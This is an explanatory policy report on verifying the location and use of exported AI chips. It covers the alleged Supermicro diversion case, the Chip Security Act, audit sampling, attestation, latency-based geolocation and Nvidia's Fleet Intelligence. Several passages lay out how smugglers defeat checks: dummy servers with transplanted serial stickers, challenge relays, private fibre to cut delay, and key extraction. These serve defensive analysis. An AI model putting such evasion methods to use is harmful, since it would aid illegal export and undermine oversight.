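2. The men and the executives wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
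4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to customers in China, without the American licence that the law required.

The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

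By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China. The group had filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. Supermicro's auditors inspected some of the replicas in August 2025.

In December the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the servers. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies before the visit. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the officer, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

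Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. The original indictment charged him with conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. He also admitted to a fourth count, concerning obstruction of justice. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, and neither side has said whether he will cooperate against the others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

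Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Patel reports that Liaw's trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro that might matter to his defence. Sun's plea makes it more likely that the scheme took place, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did.

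Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company, and Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

### What a paper register would have recorded

If the indictment is right, many of the records in this case were accurate. The table separates them from the false ones.

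| Record | True or false, on the prosecution's account |
|---|---|
| Supermicro's sale of the servers to Company-1 | True |
| Delivery to Company-1 in Southeast Asia | True |
| Statement that Company-1 was the end user | False |
| Leases showing enough data-centre space | False |
| Serial numbers on the dummies | Probably real numbers, but on the wrong objects |
| Sale or delivery to the customer in China | Hidden from Supermicro and the US government |

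A register that relied on these companies' reports would have listed Company-1 as the owner and end user, and its warehouse as the location. The entries would have matched each other and the stickers on the dummies. A transparency log with honest witnesses would have preserved every entry, including the false ones.

A Chinese customer who paid for B200 chips and received them had no reason to complain, unlike the patients who found the wrong tablets in their HIV medicine.

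A register could still have helped officials to ask better questions. They could have added up Company-1's purchases from every supplier and compared the total with its electricity use. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1,700 servers, worth $510 million at $300,000 each, would need about 17 megawatts. A power company's records would be harder to fake than a lease. If Company-1 replied that the servers were still in storage, officials could ask why it had left such expensive, fast-ageing equipment unused.

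The register would also help if one of the servers later turned up in China with its number intact. Officials could use the number to identify Company-1 as the last registered owner, much as Gilead traced a used bottle of Biktarvy to a pharmacy in Philadelphia. It would be too late to recover the chips, but the government could stop further sales to Company-1.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

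The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect diverted AI chips, and would allow the department to keep a register. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add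 the Act and two other chip bills to the defence package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The leaders had not yet released the final text, so the provisions below come from Huizenga's June version and may change.

That version covers advanced chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers that contain them. Within a year of the Act's passage, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any of these products that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could choose from a menu:

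- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

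The second option requires an American company or its subsidiary to continuously control, operate, repair and dispose of the chips. A large American cloud company could probably do this in its own foreign data centres, but Company-1 could not have done it by itself. Company-1 could have chosen audits if Commerce had allowed them, and it allegedly passed an audit in August 2025 using a warehouse full of dummies.

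Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text does not direct it to require a kill switch, any feature that might impair a chip's performance, or physical changes to a chip for location checks. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

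The register itself is optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of the products, including each one's location and current end-user, and may require anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports them to supply the information. It may also verify an exported chip's owner and location. This record would be closer to a list of current holders than to a drug pedigree, because the text doesn't require Commerce to keep the names of earlier owners.

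Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because governments could later use it to verify an AI treaty as well as to catch smugglers. Rehman supports the bill, but claims no legal expertise and was commenting on the March version. That version also required companies to tell Commerce when a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. The June version says only that the final rule "may include" this requirement. If the rule omits it, a company could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding and have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

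None of the text's requirements apply to chips in the United States. This would have made little difference in the Supermicro case, where the servers left the country as declared exports to a named customer. It matters more in a case like the one in Tampa, where an American shell company allegedly bought the chips and then smuggled them out. Neither the domestic sale nor the hidden export would create an entry, so the register might have no record of a chip that later appeared in Shenzhen.

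Shavit's register would need those domestic entries even if nobody smuggled chips, because it is meant to account for the chips used in large training runs. A register that left out every chip in American data centres would be little help in checking American developers.

Chips already abroad are probably another gap. The requirement for a security mechanism applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that arrived in a Malaysian data centre last year might not need one until somebody moved it. Commerce could still check the chip's owner and location. The drug industry had a similar problem with old stock that had no serial numbers, but medicines don't stay in use for years as chips do.

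### How many servers an inspector must check

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip to discover that some are missing. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 servers and has secretly sold 5 percent of them. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see each of those servers. The chance that any one of them is present is 0.95. If the inspector asks for 59, the chance that all of them are present is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

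0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

So there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one is missing. With 58 servers, the chance falls just below 95 percent.

The number of servers the inspector needs to ask for hardly depends on how many the company owns. If 5 percent are missing, the inspector needs to ask for 45 out of 100 or 57 out of 1,000. The share that is missing matters far more. The inspector needs to ask for 299 servers if the company has sold 1 percent of them, and 29 if it has sold 10 percent.

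The inspector must choose which servers to check from the register, not from the shelves. If 500 of the company's 10,000 servers are missing, an inspector who walks around the building and checks 59 servers will find nothing wrong, because the missing ones are not there to be picked. The company must not choose the sample either, or it will produce 59 servers that it still has.

The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector can recognise a substitute. Suppose the company has replaced each missing server with a dummy, and the inspector has a 20 percent chance of spotting each dummy. Then the chance of finding a problem with any one server is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, and the sample has to grow to 299 servers.

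| Chance of recognising a dummy | Sample needed when 5% of servers are dummies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 20% | 299 |
| 10% | 598 |
| 0% | No sample is large enough |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, since they are calculated as if each dummy gave the inspector a separate chance to notice something. If the same supplier made all the dummies, an inspector who was fooled by the first would probably be fooled by the rest. In the Supermicro case, if prosecutors are right that there were thousands of dummies, almost any sample should have contained one, so a larger sample would have added little. An inspector would have learned more by opening one server and trying to start it than by reading the stickers on 598.

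How much notice a company gets is just as important. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or unannounced, and compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections. A company that knows the date can borrow servers from another site or prepare dummies, as Sun and the other broker allegedly did in December. Inspecting several sites on the same day would make borrowing harder.

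The missing servers may also all come from one site. Suppose the company's register lists 500 servers at each of 20 sites, but one site is empty. A random sample of 59 servers from the whole register has the usual 95 percent chance of including at least one listed at the empty site. But the sample is likely to be spread over nearly all the sites, which could mean visits to several countries. If the inspector visits only three sites, chosen at random, to save on travel, the chance of picking the empty one is 15 percent.

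### Who pays, and how much

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Act's extra work for Commerce would take the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, which would leave few people to inspect servers. If opening and starting a server takes half an hour, one inspector would need almost four working days to check a sample of 59, not counting travel.

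CBO also expected the cost to private companies to fall below $214 million, the threshold at which federal law treats such a mandate as major. That estimate covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to supply information on request. It leaves out the cost of audits, location checks and the other mechanisms, because new conditions for getting a licence don't count as a mandate under that law. The bill requires Commerce to analyse those costs in a report due 210 days after it passes.

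The chip industry has opposed the bill. But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Tracking may still be expensive, but Nvidia's position weakens any argument that it can't work. In the same month, the columnist Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

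Supporters think the bill asks for too little or allows too much time. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip to carry a tag that identifies its destination. Rehman complains that Commerce now has a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in an earlier version, and that stronger ones might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but gives no direct evidence.

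Tracking is easier to afford for AI chips than it was for cheap medicines because the chips are much more expensive. An audit that cost $300 per server would add 0.1 percent to the price of a $300,000 machine. The cost would fall unevenly, however. A large American cloud company could probably prepare its statements from its existing inventory system, while a small foreign data centre might have to pay for outside auditors or install new software. Small pharmacies complained of a similarly uneven burden under the DSCSA.

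## Checking a chip's identity and location after it is sold

In the Supermicro case, real stickers and a hair dryer were allegedly enough to make a dummy look like a server full of AI chips. A sticker on a medicine bottle has the same weakness, and the bottle has no built-in way to prove its identity. An AI chip can hold a secret key and use it to answer a question that nobody has asked before. An inspector can also time the answer to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

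### From the factory key to the signed reply

Engineers call this kind of signed answer an attestation. Designs vary, but a check on chip 9001 might go like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in a protected part of the chip.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to chip 9001.
3. Months later, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, say 8314.
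4. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the hash and 8314 together.
5. The inspector's computer checks the maker's signature on the certificate.
6. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature, and confirms that the reply contains 8314.
7. It compares the firmware hash with the maker's list of approved versions.

As with the copy-resistant tags that cryptographers designed for medicines, the random number has to be new each time so that a smuggler can't replay an old reply. But the database for those tags has to store every tag's secret key. An inspector who checks a chip needs only public keys, so a thief who breaks into the inspector's computer can't use those keys to imitate a chip.

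| Claim about chip 9001 | Does a valid reply establish it? |
|---|---|
| Something holding the chip's key answered after the inspector asked | Yes |
| The chip runs approved firmware | Yes, if the part of the chip that calculates the hash is sound |
| The thing that answered is chip 9001 | Only if nobody has extracted the key |
| The chip is in the data centre named in the register | No |
| The registered owner still controls it | No |
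| Nobody is using it for a forbidden customer | No |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check serial numbers first and then use attestation to confirm the result. A non-working replica with a copied serial number would fail attestation because it can't sign the inspector's challenge. But a smuggler could hide a small computer inside a replica in Malaysia and have it forward each challenge to the real chip in Shanghai. The reply would have a valid signature but arrive late, so the inspector also needs to time it.

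### How far away the chip can be

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the challenge and measures the time until the reply arrives. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The reply time also includes the time the chip spends calculating its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit.

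*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example with real internet measurements. A Japanese company buys a chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. The table converts the report's one-way times to round trips and adds the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

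| Chip's real location | Round trip to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | About 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | About 7,270 km |

Shanghai is roughly 1,365 km from Osaka. The first reply rules out Shanghai if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. It falls just short of doing so if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, though a second landmark in Tokyo would settle the matter. The second reply shows only that the chip could be in China, and a poor connection at an honestly run data centre might produce the same result. An inspector can therefore use a fast reply to clear a chip, but a slow one is only a reason to ask more questions.

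Slow replies from honest chips are common because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In one example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Based on its own trials with real ping times, IAPS thought the vacuum limit might fail to clear an honest chip more than half the time.

### Adding delay and removing it

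A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this makes the chip look farther away and gives the inspector even less reason to clear it. If the Shanghai chip waits another 20 milliseconds before answering Osaka, its maximum possible distance from Osaka, calculated at fibre speed, grows from 4,848 to 6,848 km.

This protection depends on using each reply time only as a limit on distance. Some systems combine the times from many landmarks to estimate where a computer probably is, and a smuggler can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

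Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can add delay but can't reduce it. Physics sets a minimum delay, but a smuggler can get closer to it by using a more direct route than the ordinary internet. The ordinary route from Shanghai to Osaka took 48 milliseconds, while a straight private fibre would need about 14. If the inspector clears only chips that reply to Osaka within 10 milliseconds, a Shanghai chip using that fibre would still fail. It would pass if the cut-off were 20 milliseconds.

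A large-scale smuggler could afford a private line. IAPS estimates that renting one fibre between the Russian city of Kaliningrad and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A smuggler with 1,000 servers would pay at most $117 a month for each $300,000 server. The inspector's best defence is to put landmarks close to the data centres and set a strict cut-off, although this causes more false alarms.

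### Field tests

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary internet computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that located computers to within 100 km across much of its coverage area. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, reports that the American part of this test used 450 landmarks and that another team achieved similar accuracy in Europe with 80. According to IAPS, the best recent methods have a median error below 10 km, but only with excellent landmark coverage.

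*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) comes closer to the inspector's problem because it tested claims about location. It checked public servers that network companies let outsiders run tests from. At 9 of 18 providers, round-trip times showed that at least one server could not be where the company or its records placed it. Unlike a smuggler, these companies presumably weren't trying to beat the test.

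Engineers have also built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km) but does not describe a test. An error of that size hardly matters for a chip in Tokyo, but it could leave unclear whether a chip in Gdansk is in Poland or Russia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near such borders may need unusually accurate checks.

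A national system would also produce false alarms. If 100,000 correctly located chips each responded once a day and 0.1 percent replied too slowly, inspectors would receive 100 false alerts a day. The design note recommends taking the fastest of about 20 measurements and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue for hours or days. This would filter out delays caused by temporary network congestion, but not those at a data centre whose traffic always takes an indirect route.

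### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia already runs a free service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. The company announced it in December 2025 as optional software for customers who wanted to monitor large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip it sells. A small program on each server sends readings such as power use, temperature, memory and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The program's code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

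Two other functions matter more for tracking. The service uses attestation to check a chip's identity and firmware, and it can indicate where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a location check that times a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

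On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use the tool to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Earlier that month, the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners.

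Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 140,000 chips in the median estimate of smuggling to China in 2024 alone. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as companies that say they will use the chips themselves, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. Even if Company-1 had enrolled every server, the service could have checked the signatures of the Blackwell B200s but not those of the older Hopper H100s and H200s. This seems to be a limit of the service more than of the hardware, since the working prototype of the location check ran on H100s.

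The program can also save its readings to a file on a computer that isn't online. An auditor should treat such a file with caution, because the company could have recorded it months earlier unless it contains a signed answer to the auditor's own random number. The auditor also can't measure response time from a file.

Companies may adopt the tool voluntarily if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, worried that new export rules would slow down honest customers in Malaysia. But he said his firm would promise to install the tool if that got orders approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

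### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. It said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and warned that they might damage trust in American chips.

Nvidia sounded more confident in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist. He recalled its representatives responding to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account, as Newsroom America notes. Foster also wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

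Other evidence also suggests that location checks are feasible. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop". In 2025, independent experts told Reuters that Foster was right to describe the technology as readily available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two of Reuters' sources said Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is further evidence of feasibility.

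Reviews of the technology disagree mainly about how soon it could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce the timing check in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it highly feasible but gives a timeline of two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software versions a near-term option but says tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

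The cost is also uncertain but looks modest. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the landmarks alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure comes to $125 per chip per year if spread over 100,000 chips.

The SIA is right that nobody has tested these mechanisms worldwide against determined smugglers, but "infeasible" is too strong for a system that companies can build and some opponents could evade. The SIA's members have a better argument about data centres kept offline for security, because a landmark can't reach those chips. The bill allows for this by letting the Commerce Department accept audits or company statements.

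The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects that attackers could use a compulsory tracking mechanism to find chips in sensitive American systems or disable them. The danger is greater if the mechanism can switch a chip off than if it can only respond to queries. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and prevent a chip without a verified licence from connecting.

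### Chips that don't answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the timing check works only once someone has installed and connected the chip, so smugglers can divert it during shipping or storage without producing a suspicious reading. If nobody had enrolled Company-1's servers, Fleet Intelligence would have had no record of them going missing.

If a register lists the chips that should reply to a check, a missing reply is useful evidence. Suppose Company-1 registers 10,000 chips and 4,000 never answer. An official could stop the next shipment without knowing where those chips are. The company might say that they are in storage or have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips should produce about 45 replacements a year, so a claim of 4,000 failures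 would not be credible. But a smuggler who sold 15 working chips and included them among 60 reported failures might not be caught.

The smuggler can also keep the chips in Malaysia for a year, where they respond to location checks, and then move them. Frequent checks would reveal the move sooner, but the inspector would still have to trace the chips after they stopped responding.

These checks also don't detect remote use. If somebody rents a chip in Malaysia to a customer in Shenzhen, the chip will still sign correctly and reply from the right place.

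### Extracted keys and chip fingerprints

The most serious technical threat is someone extracting the secret key from the chip. They could leave a small computer with a copy of the key in Malaysia, where it would answer every challenge on time, and run the real chip offline in Shanghai without the register showing anything wrong.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia's protection for these keys isn't meant to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, and they cite published laboratory research on extracting secrets from chips. Extraction takes skill and expensive equipment, and if every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one. It is therefore a poor plan for someone selling a few hundred chips, but a government might find it worthwhile.

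Old firmware is another weak point, because the maker's fix for a security hole doesn't help if the owner can reinstall an earlier version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but it is probably not secure enough, so governments might need new chips.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its small physical differences from manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. A random number changes the race each time, so a smuggler can't replay an old result. They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent.

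The result is promising but a long way from a working register. A fingerprint that distinguishes 24 chips may not distinguish a million, and the researchers haven't shown that it stays the same as a chip ages or warms up. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem for a location check that depends on milliseconds. If a smuggler made the program 1 percent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide the round-trip delay over 2,900 km of fibre.

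Someone would also have to record the chip's answers before selling it, because there is no public key to check them against. In the accuracy test, Tee and Happel used eight recorded runs for each random number. At that rate, recording answers for one new number per day over a five-year working life would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

### When the maker is the weak point

Most of these designs depend entirely on the chip's maker. Nvidia puts the keys in its chips, approves the firmware and runs the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which Fleet Intelligence uses to check replies. If the service goes down, customers who rely on it can't verify their chips. A corrupt employee could make the service approve replies from missing chips. Nvidia also loses a customer whenever it reports one, so even an honest company has a reason not to investigate closely.

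The easiest improvement is to divide the landmarks among several operators. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a computer's apparent location by about 700 km. The design note recommends spreading landmarks over several providers and regions, and uses the method from *BFT-PoLoc*, which still works if a minority of landmarks report false data. Suppose three independent operators each have a landmark near a data centre, and each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt.

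| Operators that must clear a chip | Chance that corrupt operators can clear a missing chip | Chance that corrupt operators can block an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

The two-of-three rule is a sensible compromise if the operators don't all rent their servers from the same cloud company. But extra landmarks don't help if a thief steals the maker's signing key. The thief could then give an ordinary computer in Malaysia a certificate in the name of chip 9001. The computer would sign correctly and reply quickly, so three honest operators would all clear it.

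Replacing a stolen signing key would be difficult because inspectors could no longer be sure which certificates were genuine. A public log of certificates, with independent witnesses, would limit the damage. The maker would enter each certificate before selling the chip, and inspectors would reject any second certificate for the same chip. The log wouldn't stop the maker from entering a false certificate at the start, but officials could compare the number of entries with the foundry's output. Chips could also generate their own secret keys, so that the maker would have no copies to lose.

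An inspector could more easily do without the maker's checking service. Anyone can check a signature with the right public key, so an inspector could keep the maker's public key, the list of approved firmware and the list of cancelled certificates on a laptop. The laptop would work during an outage, and the maker wouldn't learn which data centre the inspector was visiting. But the laptop's lists might be out of date and omit a certificate that the maker cancelled yesterday.

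The effect of an outage depends on what happens to a chip that nobody can check. If the system only reports to inspectors, a day's outage leaves a day's gap in the records. Under a rule like the one Foster plans, a failed licence server could stop thousands of honest customers' chips from working. Letting chips run for a month on their last valid licence would avoid that, but would give a smuggler a month of use.

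Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which officials would pick serial numbers at random from a register and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. It doesn't need the maker's service, its landmarks or an internet connection. As with an inspector's visit, 59 random requests would probably expose a company that had lost 5 percent of its chips. A replica with the right number on it could fool embassy staff, so they would need to power up each chip and test it. That test would depend on the maker's certificate unless the staff had the chip's fingerprint. A 48-hour deadline might also give a smuggler time to bring the chip back, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about five and a half hours.

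## Records of training runs and model weights

Location checks can't detect when a lawful owner rents a chip to a company that could not legally buy it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, which used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. To learn how those chips were used, an inspector needs records of the training runs and perhaps of the resulting models.

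### The November 2026 remote access rule

For years, US export rules did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this freedom to rent out chips when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026.

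Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS decides applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it receives its chips also needs a licence, and Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement binds later owners who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

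"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, an exporter multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over linked buildings.

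The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute at any one time, but not for how long. Suppose a company rents 750 H100s for a year, about 31.5 million seconds, and achieves 40 percent of their peak speed:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is about 30 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 and nearly four times that of Google's PaLM, using figures from Shavit's 2023 proposal for a chip register. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at this speed. So the rule leaves room for substantial models, but a company would need a licence to carry out the largest runs in a rented data centre.

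The total depends heavily on how efficiently the customer uses the chips, which would perform 4.7 × 10^24 operations at 20 percent of peak speed and 11.8 × 10^24 at 50 percent. An auditor can check the estimate against the finished model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token (a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. If the customer's chips performed 9.5 × 10^24, the remaining 3.5 × 10^24 might have gone to failed experiments or an undeclared second model.

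The rule also requires the data centre to check its customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a shell company can hide its ownership as easily when renting chips as when buying them. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for a recommender and train a language model on them at night.

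The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule that, according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Chris McGuire, who used to work on technology at the State Department, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. If he is right, BIS may enforce it half-heartedly. BIS may also face disputes over whether earlier rentals were legal, since the law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements on that question contestable.

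Within a week of the rule, sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for such equipment, blamed the rule for the surge, and two other people said the chips were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The rule evidently deterred some of this business, but it also led sellers to put these chips up for resale while B300 servers were still on offer in China. A register would therefore have to track more changes of owner.

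### Snapshots from inside the chip

To distinguish a recommender from a forbidden training run, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed. Shavit proposes to get it from the chips' own memory:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of this copy and saves the hash where the owner can't change it. The owner stores the copy.
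3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data, the settings and full copies of the weights from various stages, called checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks chips at random from the register, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
5. The inspector tests whether that transcript could have produced the snapshot.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load an innocent model just beforehand.

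Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses them for a run the size of PaLM's. At full speed, this would occupy about 990 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has roughly a 1 percent chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95 percent chance that it saved at least one during the run. The chance that a chosen chip contains evidence is about 0.94 percent. An inspector who checks 245 chips will find some with a probability of:

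1 − (1 − 0.0094)^245 ≈ 0.90

That means 245 chips a month, or nearly 3,000 a year. In Shavit's figures for other runs, also based on a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days, larger runs are much easier to detect because they need more chips.

| Training run | Operations | Chips to inspect a year, owner has 1,000 | Chips to inspect a year, owner has 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 |
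| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 |
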